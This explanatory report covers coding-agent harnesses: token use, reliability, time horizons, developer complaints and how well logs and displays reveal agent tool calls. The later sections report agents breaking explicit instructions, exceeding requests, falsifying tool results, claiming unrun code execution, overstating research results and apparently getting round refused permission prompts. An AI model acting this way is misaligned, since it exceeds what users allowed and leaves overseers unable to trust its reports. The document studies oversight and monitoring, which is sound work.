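With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code took an average of 88 steps and sent the model about 75,000 tokens per step, or 6.6 million in total. OpenCode took 55 steps and sent 35,000 tokens per step, or 1.9 million in total. The extra spending brought no detectable gain in solved tasks, as Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts over two runs and OpenCode solved 36. Each solved task cost ¥4.28 in Claude Code and ¥1.36 in OpenCode.

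A harness that adds few tokens to each step can still use more tokens overall. Claude Code's instructions and tool definitions take up 16,600 tokens at every step, while mini-SWE-agent's take up only 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent needed 141 steps to Claude Code's 104, and it used the most tokens of the harnesses compared because its history kept growing.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, reported a much larger difference, measured in tokens per solved task. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger set of command-line tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench. They then divided all the tokens used, including those in failed attempts, by the number of tasks solved.

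| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

With each model, the harnesses' pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks, which could be due to chance. Token use differed by a factor of about 40. The harnesses also tended to fail in different ways with both models. Goose more often gave up without a solution, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong one, and OpenCode tended to run out of time rather than turns because it had no turn limit.

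The factor of 40 is doubtful because it relies on the total Goose reports. With Qwen, that total averages roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is less than even mini-SWE-agent sends in instructions and its tool definition, so Goose's total probably omits text that Goose sent repeatedly. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one possible cause, but they also call the ratio robust. In the revised *Harness-Bench*, OpenCode used between 0.8 and 3.7 times as many tokens as Goose, depending on the model.

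Other evidence still supports large differences in token use. Vats and Golev cite results from Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one harness with 3.9 million input tokens and 52.1% in another with 256.9 million. Dan and colleagues found a smaller difference with Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every harness.

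### Why the studies seem to disagree

A gap of 27.4 points and an average difference of 0.2 can both be correct because the studies compared different kinds of harnesses. Every harness must let the model inspect and change files, return the results to it, keep the conversation within the context window and deliver the finished work in a usable form. If a harness fails at one of these, the score can drop sharply, as OpenClaw's did when the model had to write its patch by hand.

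The three harnesses in Liu and Han's study all meet these requirements on most tasks, so their experiment mainly measures refinements. The studies with large gaps included a wider range of harnesses. With the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and Han's three coding harnesses scored within about 3 points of each other on the larger set, while Zheng and colleagues' seven harnesses ranged from 71.5% for GenericAgent to 81.7% for Hermes, averaged over three runs. The two studies also used different tasks, so the choice of harnesses may not explain the whole difference.

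A harness can meet the basic requirements with little code. Barbaste and colleagues note that mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines, yet its reported results on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. They conclude that larger harnesses differ mainly in safety, recovery, cost management and room for extensions. These differences matter to users, but a benchmark that checks only the final code does not measure them.

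More elaborate harnesses did not help on longer work either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of requests. No model scored higher in Codex CLI, OpenHands or pi than in mini-SWE-agent, and in five of the twelve comparisons the score was clearly lower.

A weak model may need more from its harness than a strong one. In the revised *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Goose has no tool for reading text files, and Qwen kept trying to call one, while other models used the shell. These failed calls occurred in 33 of the 261 tasks that Yao and colleagues inspected, so they explain only part of the gap.

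### How well a model fits its harness

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI develop both models and harnesses, and a model may work best with the tools it was trained with. In an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues, cited by Liu and Han, models trained further on trajectories from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models' scores varied far less.

Some comparisons of commercial models fit this pattern. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses. But a Qwen model also did best in Claude Code, so that harness may have suited both the tasks and the Claude models.

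In *EverydayBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 25 of 77 everyday digital tasks in Codex, 17 in Goose, 16 in pi and 10 in Qwen Code. On the general tasks in the revised *Harness-Bench*, however, GPT-5.6 Luna and the two larger GPT-5.6 models all scored higher in Claude Code than in Codex.

Liu and Han also found little or no advantage from running a model in its own developer's harness. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other harnesses on 391 of the easier tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant, and it had no lead on the hard tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's harness, which was within the range of its results in the other three.

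How well a harness suits a model can depend on the model's settings. When Liu and Han stopped Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from reasoning before each reply, its pass rate fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. A team choosing a harness would therefore learn most from repeated runs on its own tasks, with the exact model and settings it plans to use.

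## Reliability over many steps

A coding agent can solve a task and then fail it on the next attempt, as happened in Liu and Han's reruns. A single pass rate doesn't distinguish between capability (whether the agent can solve a task at all), consistency (whether it solves the task every time), and recovery (whether it notices and repairs its own errors before it finishes).

### Two agents with the same pass rate

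Suppose one agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have a pass rate of 50%, but the second agent's chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

| | Always solves half its tasks | Solves every task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At least one success in five attempts | 0.50 | 0.97 |
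| Five successes in five attempts (pass^5) | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The inconsistent agent is more capable because it can solve every task. A harness could run it five times and keep a result that passes a check, provided the check recognizes a correct solution. Retrying doesn't help the consistent agent, but a programmer who knows which tasks it can solve could let it work on those unsupervised.

Real agents fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it solved each task in that last group half the time, its pass rate would be 50% and its pass^5 about 0.34.

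The tools also affect consistency. Adding typed tools to a shell improved it for all three models in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

### Whether newer models are more reliable

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task. The tasks came from GAIA, which tests general assistants on research and file handling, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Neither benchmark tests software repair, so the results apply to coding agents only indirectly.

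They measure consistency on one task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five attempts have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the score does not measure capability.

Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Part of this score depends on whether the agent takes the same actions and uses the same resources each time. A programmer may not care if two correct repairs involved different actions, so the overall score can understate progress that matters to users.

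Rewording a request without changing its meaning affected many models' success rates. The newest models were generally better at estimating their average chance of success, but on GAIA their confidence was no better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user choose which results to check.

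### The compounding-error argument

If an agent has the same 99% chance of getting each step right, and its errors are independent, the chance that 100 steps all go right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 200 steps it is about 13%. If the agent also can't correct its errors, this suggests that it needs almost perfect accuracy at each step to finish long tasks.

Errors are often not independent. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk at each step. The average risk is still 1% per step, but about 57% of the 100-step tasks finish without an error because the errors are concentrated in the risky half. GPT-5's results show this clustering, since most tasks near the limit of its ability had the same outcome on every attempt.

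Failures also cluster in real projects. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for failures that developers complained about. The chance of finding one in a session was 52% if the previous session in the same repository had one, and 34% otherwise. One error can also lead to another, for example when an agent acts on a false statement in a summary.

The assumption that errors are final matters most for coding, where an agent can usually edit a file again. An agent that noticed and repaired nine out of ten errors would cut its effective error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step, and would complete a 100-step task about 90% of the time.

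Agents recover well from some faults. Rabanser and colleagues simulated failed service calls, login errors and broken tool calls, with a fault probability of 20%. Most models scored almost as well as they did without the faults. But recovery is easier in these cases because a failed call usually returns an error message, whereas no such message alerts an agent to a plausible but wrong date.

Steps also differ in risk. Listing a folder rarely goes wrong, but deciding which function causes a bug often does. If 98 steps always succeed and two each fail half the time, the average success rate per step is 99%, but the whole task succeeds only 25% of the time. Reliable checks after the two risky steps would catch every error.

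The 37% is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent. Clustering and recovery can make the true figure much higher, while a few very risky steps can make it lower.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. It first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to attempt it. It then runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

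The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both horizons for that model as METR first published them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimates for the best models of February and March 2026:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Best public models, early 2026 | about 12 hours (range 5–61 hours) | about 1.5 hours (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) |
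| Companies' internal models, early 2026 | probably 16 hours or more | probably 3–4 hours |

METR published the newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures have normally been horizons at 50% success. If the working-week figure is too, and the 50% horizon is still about eight times the 80% horizon, as it was in early 2026, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about five hours at 80%.

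The gap between the two horizons also provides a test of the compounding-error argument. With a constant error rate of 1%, an agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22, a ratio of about 3.1 that is the same for any constant error rate. In METR's data, the 50% horizon is roughly four to ten times the 80% horizon. If the number of steps grows in proportion to human time, a constant error rate that gives 50% success at 12 hours would give 92% at an hour and a half, but METR's estimate is 80%. Agents fail more short tasks than a constant error rate predicts, which makes sense if some short tasks are too hard for them and some long ones are easy.

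Tasks also do not get steadily harder for AI systems as they get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that took humans two minutes. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller advance than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

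A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's human testers were new to each task, so they probably took longer than someone who already knew the project would.

The exact horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Checking the agents' work is also difficult. Metavert reports that METR rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agent had not solved the task legitimately.

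A 99% horizon would be more useful for unattended work, but METR does not publish one. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Where failures arise

An error can enter at any point in the agent's loop. These are examples from the booking job:

| Where the failure arises | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
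| Misread request | The agent changes the guest's stored booking instead of the code | The programmer's review |
| Wrong tool | It fetches the page's text, so it misses the date that a script redraws | Opening the page in a browser |
| Wrong arguments | It edits the departure function instead of the arrival function | The failed arrival test |
| Misread result | It takes a failed search to mean that no other date code exists | Reading the error message |
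| Weak check | It runs only the 42 tests, which do not cover the browser script | A check of the live page |
| Early stop | It finishes after the edit without running any tests | A harness rule that requires a test run |

A single failure often involves several of these errors. For example, an agent may introduce a fault by passing the wrong argument and editing the wrong function, then leave the fault in place by stopping early without testing.

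In Hou and colleagues' tests on long business tasks, GPT-5.4 gave tools the wrong arguments more often than it chose the wrong tool. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model was especially prone to stopping early when it had no stored plan.

### What developers complain about

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, using logs that developers had made public. They looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. GPT-5.4 found 29,896 candidates, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that the conversation supported. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of these to be genuine.

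The shares below add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. The right-hand column gives the closest match in the classification above.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Where the failure arose |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% | No close match |
| Misunderstood what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Misread request |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | Weak check or early stop |
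| Wrote incorrect code | 17.82% | Wrong arguments in an edit |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the fault | 11.56% | Misread result |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Misread request |
| Used a faulty command or tool call | 2.87% | Wrong tool or arguments |

The most common failure has no close match because the agent had usually received a clear instruction and did not follow it. In one case, a developer asked for a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Misunderstandings more often began with a gap in the request. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, but the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls.

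Faulty commands make up a small share of these complaints, although they can be common within trajectories, as they were for Qwen with bash alone. The shell reports such errors immediately, so the agent can often fix them before the developer sees them. Among episodes whose outcome was clear from the logs, agents fixed about 20% of faulty commands themselves, compared with 3% of all failures.

The paper's summary states that 91.49% of visible resolutions required explicit correction by the user, but only 1,504 of the 16,118 episodes had a visible resolution. The agent fixed the problem in 1,376 of these after the developer objected and in 45 on its own, and the developer took over in the other 83. The logs did not show how the remaining 90.67% of episodes ended, so the 91.49% figure is not the share of all failures that users had to correct.

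The study also cannot show how often agents recover from their own errors, because it counted an episode only if the developer objected. An agent that broke a test and fixed it before replying would normally not appear in the data.

How often users correct agents depends heavily on what counts as a correction. Tang and colleagues found 0.13 correction episodes per user message in code editors and 0.05 in terminal sessions. They also cite a study of 6,000 terminal sessions by Baumann and colleagues, in which users pushed back in 41% of turns.

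Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. The shares of episodes involving incorrect code and wrong diagnoses shrank, while the shares involving violated instructions and inaccurate reports grew. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than following a developer's restrictions, because working code is easier to test for. The data don't test this explanation, and the mix of agents and users also changed.

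### Passing tests and acceptable work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch judges it by the standards it applies to its employees.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A model can average 82% and still fail every task if each piece of work lacks something essential. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

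In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so a model reviewing its own work may miss these problems. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

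In contrast, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in Dan and colleagues' repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. Some of the difference arises because much of Epoch's work is not programming. Software tests also measure only part of what makes a change acceptable.

Tests can miss required behaviour. Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks from the benchmark, mainly because their tests were too weak. One task asked for a cache, but the tests covered only its error handling, so an agent could pass with a cache that never stored or returned anything.

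A change can also pass every relevant test and still be a poor repair. On the booking site, the agent could fix the confirmation page by adding one day to every date. The server runs on New York time, so the page would show 14 March and all 42 tests would pass. If the team later moved the server to London, guests would see 15 March. A reviewer would probably reject this repair, because it hides the time-zone error instead of removing it.

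METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Baumann and colleagues, cited by Tang and colleagues, found that only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits. The other 56% was not necessarily bad, since developers may have removed some of it because they changed their minds.

Tests can also reject acceptable work. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the instructions told the agent to use a folder's name for an application, and two agents reported `Sample.app`. The hidden test expected `Sample`, but the instructions didn't say to remove the extension. Dan and colleagues found that unstated requirements like this were the main defect in 141 of the original 731 tasks. They repaired 119 of these, usually by adding the missing requirement to the instructions, and discarded the other 22.

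## The record, the display and the agent's own account

A programmer who reviews the booking repair can read the changed lines and rerun the tests. Neither shows what else the agent did along the way. Suppose it prepared the project by running `python3 setup.py`, and the file contains this:

```python
import subprocess
import hotel_rates

subprocess.run(["pip", "install", "-q", "-r", "requirements.txt"])
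hotel_rates.download()      # requests prices from a supplier's server
print("Setup complete")
```

Five different things can then answer to the phrase "what the agent did":

| | For this command |
|---|---|
| What ran | Python, the installer pip, perhaps setup code inside the packages, and a request to the supplier |
| What the harness logged | One shell call, with the command and the output "Setup complete" |
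| What the screen showed | The command, or just a line such as "Ran 1 command" |
| What the agent reported | "The project is set up." |
| What the user took in | The project is ready |

The harness's log correctly records that the agent used one tool, the shell, to run one command. It contains no web search, fetch or MCP call, but the machine contacted at least one outside server and probably two, since pip usually downloads packages. A programmer who wants to know whether guests' data left the machine therefore needs more than the log. They need to know which processes ran, which files those processes opened and which addresses they contacted.

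If the agent read `setup.py` before running it, the transcript also contains the code above. A careful reader could then see that something requests prices from a supplier, but would have to open the `hotel_rates` module to learn what the request contains.

### Where a call drops out

A harness can log only what passes through it. When the agent closes a guest's report through the help desk's MCP server, the log includes the call to `close_report` but not the email that the help desk's own machines send to the guest. A script can also start a second coding agent. On machines that companies run for Claude Code sessions, such a nested run now gets its own session identifier and transcript by default, according to the Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026). Someone who reads only the first transcript sees the command that started the second agent and that command's output.

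The call that runs may also differ from the one the model wrote. Claude Code supports hooks, programs that the user or an organization sets to run at certain points. A hook can replace a call's arguments before the harness executes the call. A log that keeps only the model's reply would then contain a command that never ran.

The harness also makes its own requests to a model. It may use a model to summarize the conversation for compaction or to judge whether a command is safe. The agent does not choose these requests, so they won't appear in a list of its tool calls, although they include parts of the conversation and cost money.

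Subagents' calls usually appear in the log. *Can we see what an agent's sub-agents are doing?* examined three Claude Code sessions on one machine and found 70 subagents with 8,827 records between them. Each subagent had its own transcript and a small file recording its task and the tool call that started it, so it was possible to trace which agent had started each one. It was harder to tell whether a subagent was still running, since one wrote nothing for 601 seconds while active.

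The screen shows much less of this. Anthropic's *agent view* explains that subagents do not get their own rows in Claude Code's overview of running sessions. In October 2026, Anthropic changed its extension for the VS Code editor to show each background subagent as a single status line instead of streaming every step. The full transcript is still available through the `/tasks` command.

A display can hide skills in a similar way. If the agent opens a skill with the ordinary file-reading tool, a display that only counts files doesn't show whether the file was a skill or project code. Instruction files reach the model without any tool call. Since March 2026, Claude Code has had a hook event that lets a program record when an instruction file loads, but someone has to set that up.

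The display sometimes leaves out a decision instead of a call. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses an automatic check to decide whether some calls may run. Until November 2026, the main view showed nothing when that check returned no answer for a subagent's call. The display can also show something other than what the model wrote. For edits made with `sed`, Claude Code used to show a simulated preview of the change to the file. Since October it has shown the shell command and run it as written.

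The model writes the agent's own report from whatever is in its context window at that moment, not from the log or the screen. That window doesn't include subagents' individual calls, and after a compaction it may not include the agent's own earlier calls either, so the report can omit calls the model has no information about. The user may read only the final message and so never learn of those calls.

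### "Read 3 files"

Claude Code used to print the name of each file the agent read. Version 2.1.20 replaced the names with a count, such as "Read 3 files", and did the same with search patterns. People argued publicly about the change in February 2026, but the release seems to date from January. An entry of 27 January in Anthropic's changelog describes the wording of these collapsed lines ("Reading" while the agent works and "Read" when it has finished) but doesn't mention the removal of the names.

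Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, defended the change on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He wrote that at launch the product's model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or days. Longer runs produce more tool calls, and users had complained of too much output. Terminals make this worse because they offer one font size and little space, and some are slow to draw text. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before the release, and Cherny wrote, without giving figures, that most users preferred it.

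The critics mainly wanted the file names so that they could step in early. One user wrote that when they saw the wrong file on the list, they could interrupt and supply missing context, which saved thousands of tokens. A chief technology officer described a large company's repository in which several unrelated parts of the business have files with "payment" in their names. He wanted to check in the first few seconds that the agent was looking in the right part, and then turn to other work. Another user asked what was useful about a line such as "Read 4 files". Cherny replied that the display had to strike a balance, and that Anthropic did not want to hide everything. A third user still could not see how the number of files would help anyone redirect the model.

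The strongest complaint came from a screen-reader user in the thread where Boris Cherny was answering questions. Sighted users can skip text they don't need, but a screen reader speaks every line in order. The user wrote that the choice was now between "no information" and "all information", because the setting that restored the file names also added the agent's thinking and its subagents' transcripts to what the screen reader spoke.

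That setting was verbose mode, and Cherny responded by reducing what it displayed. It now showed file paths, while the agent's thinking and hook output moved behind a keyboard shortcut, with subagent output to follow in the next release. This gave the critics roughly what they had asked for, but the name still suggested much more output. Several of them kept asking for a simple option to show paths, apparently without realizing that verbose mode had changed. Cherny agreed that "in hindsight, we probably should have renamed it".

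On 17 February, Anthropic added the current file or search pattern below the summary line while the agent is working. The names disappear when the line collapses, according to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, an undated patch by an outside developer, so the change helps a user who is watching more than one who returns ten minutes later. The patch restores up to three names to the collapsed line. Its description says that Claude Code had already extracted the names but was leaving them out of the display.

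The names also remained in the transcripts on the user's disk, so the change removed information only from the screen. Tessl, which makes a package manager for skills, describes another developer's tool that reads those transcripts and displays the file reads, searches and subagents again. For the critics the change was still a real loss, because someone who reads a transcript the next day is too late to interrupt the agent.

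It isn't clear how many users lost something they relied on. Most people who comment on such a change are annoyed by it, and Anthropic has not published its own evidence. Some users who run many agents at once welcomed the less detailed display.

### A status line that a model writes

A status line such as "Read 3 files" leaves out the file names, but ordinary software computes the count from the tool calls. In a newer kind of status line, a model writes the text. By November 2026, users were complaining about the tokens this used, and Flamerix AI's *Claude Code burns ~15-20% of your tokens on a 3-word status line* offered a patch that turns off the `agent_summary` feature.

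Anthropic's changelog supports part of this complaint. An entry from 4 November mentions "subagent progress summaries" and describes how long one may wait when the prompt cache is cold, which makes sense only if a model request produces the summary. The entry gives no token counts, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 15–20% figure.

The figure is at least arithmetically possible. A model has to read some of a subagent's conversation to write even three words about its progress. If it reads the whole conversation once for every five steps the subagent takes, one in six readings is for the status line, or about 17% of the input tokens. Those tokens would cost less if they came from the cache.

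How far a user can trust the line also depends on whether software or a model wrote it. A count of files can be uninformative, but it is wrong only if the software has a bug. A model could write "Fixing time zones" while the subagent was searching the disk for a database password, and the user could not tell from the line alone that it was wrong.

### What practitioners say they understand

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how well they understand what their agents do. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, half of them in Sweden and the rest in Brazil, China, the Netherlands and Australia. Twelve of the 18 used Claude Code. They then turned the recurring answers into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. Of these, 107 went on to the questions about permissions and transparency.

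In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, 24.3% said partially, 0.9% said not at all and 1.7% were unsure. The researchers warn that such self-ratings usually exceed real understanding. The interviewees were less confident, and almost half described partial or no understanding. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me".

In the same survey, 62.6% of respondents said they had doubts about whether agents were taking the actions they claimed to take. Of the 115 respondents, 84 claimed full understanding and 72 expressed doubt, so at least 41 did both. Someone can understand in general how an agent works and still distrust what it says about a particular action, but the overlap suggests that many respondents did not take "understanding" to include knowing what the agent had actually done. The 62.6% figure does not measure how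 often agents' claims are false.

(The same percentage appears a second time in the results, by coincidence. Of the 107 people who answered a separate question on transparency, 62.6% called agents partially or conditionally transparent, 27.1% called them transparent and 8.4% said they were not.)

People mostly work out what an agent did by checking afterwards. Of the 115 respondents, 73.9% review the agent's changes by hand, 67.0% look at its reasoning, logs or trajectory, and 39.1% use another tool or agent to check. One interviewee steps in when an agent claims to have done something but doesn't show the changes. Another finds the agent's work hard to understand when only the final result is visible.

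Fewer people follow the agent closely while it works. Of the 107 respondents, who could choose several answers, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect it when necessary, but only 30.8% review changes step by step and 26.2% watch which files it reads. 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring, and 52.3% check the result at the end. The 26.2% figure gives a rough idea of how many people the change to Claude Code's display might have affected, though the survey did not record which product each respondent used.

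Subagents made this harder. An interviewee who ran several at once said of their actions and instructions, "honestly, you can't really perceive that". Another interviewee kept refusing an agent's permission requests while debugging. Eventually the agent stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. With a readable list of the agent's later commands, the interviewee might have been able to tell.

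When asked what they wanted, 57.9% of respondents chose persistent information or audit logs, 56.1% finer control over permissions and resources, and 45.8% a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. But 42.1% said they sometimes stop reading the agent's reasoning partway through, or skip it, because of limited time, fatigue or too much information. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make important actions easier to find, and that just displaying more information would not help.

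The sample limits how far these percentages generalize. Participants volunteered, many through the researchers' contacts or online groups about AI agents, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. More than half of the survey's respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The researchers also relied on what people said about their habits and did not observe them at work.

### When the agent's account is wrong

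The practitioners' doubts have some basis. In an early case, the research lab Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025. The model had no tool for running code, yet it often claimed to have run some, in one case on its own laptop, and it defended such claims when the user questioned them. Anyone who checked a record of its tool calls would have seen at once that the claims were false, because the record would have been empty.

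Newer agents do have the tools, so their false accounts are more often about results. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on its tests of the model, notes that on difficult tasks the model sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed or returned something unexpected. In these cases the record would contain a genuine call, so a reader would have to compare its output with what the agent wrote.

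An agent can also exaggerate what its results mean. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method that worked as well as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but the models overstated these results in their write-ups. A list of tool calls would not reveal the exaggeration, because the experiments did take place, so someone has to judge whether the numbers support the conclusion.

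This evidence doesn't show how often coding agents misreport their work in ordinary use. The closest figure is from Tang and colleagues' study of developers' complaints, in which 22.58% of the episodes involved an inaccurate report. If that share was the same in code editors and terminals, the study's overall rates would mean about three such complaints per 100 user messages in editors and one per 100 in terminals. Developers can complain only about false reports they notice, so the true rate could be higher.

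The basic loop does not prevent such errors, because the harness shows the final message without comparing it with the transcript. The comparison would be easy to automate for some statements. If the booking agent writes "all 42 tests pass", a program can look for the last test run and check that it succeeded and that no edit came after it. The statement "Guests now see the right date everywhere" would be harder to check automatically, because no single call in the transcript could confirm it.

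Agents' accounts are still worth reading, since agents reported a faulty credential in Alier Forment and colleagues' GitHub experiment and a faulty test in Vaid's experiments. A report of a problem also gives the user something specific to check, whereas a false report of success discourages checking.

### Can users oversee calls they do not know of?

The critics of Claude Code's display had a more general argument behind them, though nobody in the thread set it out formally. It can be put like this:

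1. To oversee an agent, a user has to know which tool calls it makes.
2. If the harness displays every call, the user will know about them.
3. If the user does not check the calls, nobody does.

There is a serious objection to each of the three premises used to conclude that a harness removes oversight when it hides tool calls and restores it when it shows them all.

Users may not need to know which calls the agent made, because they can check the outcome instead. If the changed code is clear, the tests pass and the confirmation page shows the right date, it hardly matters whether the agent found the bug in three searches or thirty. More than half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents check the result at the end, which seems reasonable for a small change to code under version control.

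This reply covers only the effects that the user inspects. Reading a file or sending its contents somewhere leaves no trace in the code. If `setup.py` had uploaded the guest list to the supplier, the confirmation page and all 42 tests would look the same. The user also can't tell from the outcome how the agent reached it, such as whether it downloaded the published fix, as many agents did in Liu and Han's early runs.

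A full display would contain too many calls for a user to read. Spending five seconds on each of those 8,827 subagent records, which came from only three sessions, would take more than 12 hours. Cherny argues for the shorter display on these grounds, and the 42.1% who sometimes skip the agent's reasoning are evidence for his argument. A full display can even make a dangerous call harder to notice than a short one would, because hundreds of harmless calls surround it.

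But most of the critics wanted only file names in place of a count, and the names take up about as many lines on the screen. The chief technology officer needed them for only a few seconds at the start. Even when a log is far too long to read, users can check it for something specific, such as whether any command opened `.env`, provided that they think to check and the log contains the relevant detail.

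One objection is that software can check the calls if the user doesn't. A program can compare every call with a list of forbidden files and addresses, and a second model can read a whole trajectory and pick out what looks wrong. This seems the most promising of the three objections, because the calls still get checked, but the checking is no longer limited by human attention.

A software reviewer needs a record, though. If it receives only the command `python3 setup.py` and the output "Setup complete", it has no more information than the programmer. It may also make the same mistakes as the agent, and someone has to tell it what matters. For example, the programmer may know that guests' names must never go to the hotel-rates supplier, which no general rule about dangerous commands would cover.

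The argument therefore doesn't justify putting every call on the screen. It holds up better as the narrower claim that nobody can oversee an effect unless it shows in the finished work or in a record that some person or program examines. On this version, leaving harmless reads off the screen does no harm. The supplier request inside `setup.py` is a problem even if the screen shows every call in full, because the request doesn't appear in any tool call.

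### What a useful record contains

For the setup command, a useful entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:14:09Z",
  "agent": "subagent-3",
  "started_by_call": "toolu_17",
  "tool": "Bash",
  "requested": "python3 setup.py",
  "executed": "python3 setup.py",
  "allowed_by": "user's rule for python3 commands",
  "exit_code": 0,
  "output_file": "results/toolu_31.txt",
  "processes": ["python3", "pip"],
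  "files_changed": ["data/rates.json"],
  "network": ["package index", "hotel-rates supplier"]
}
```

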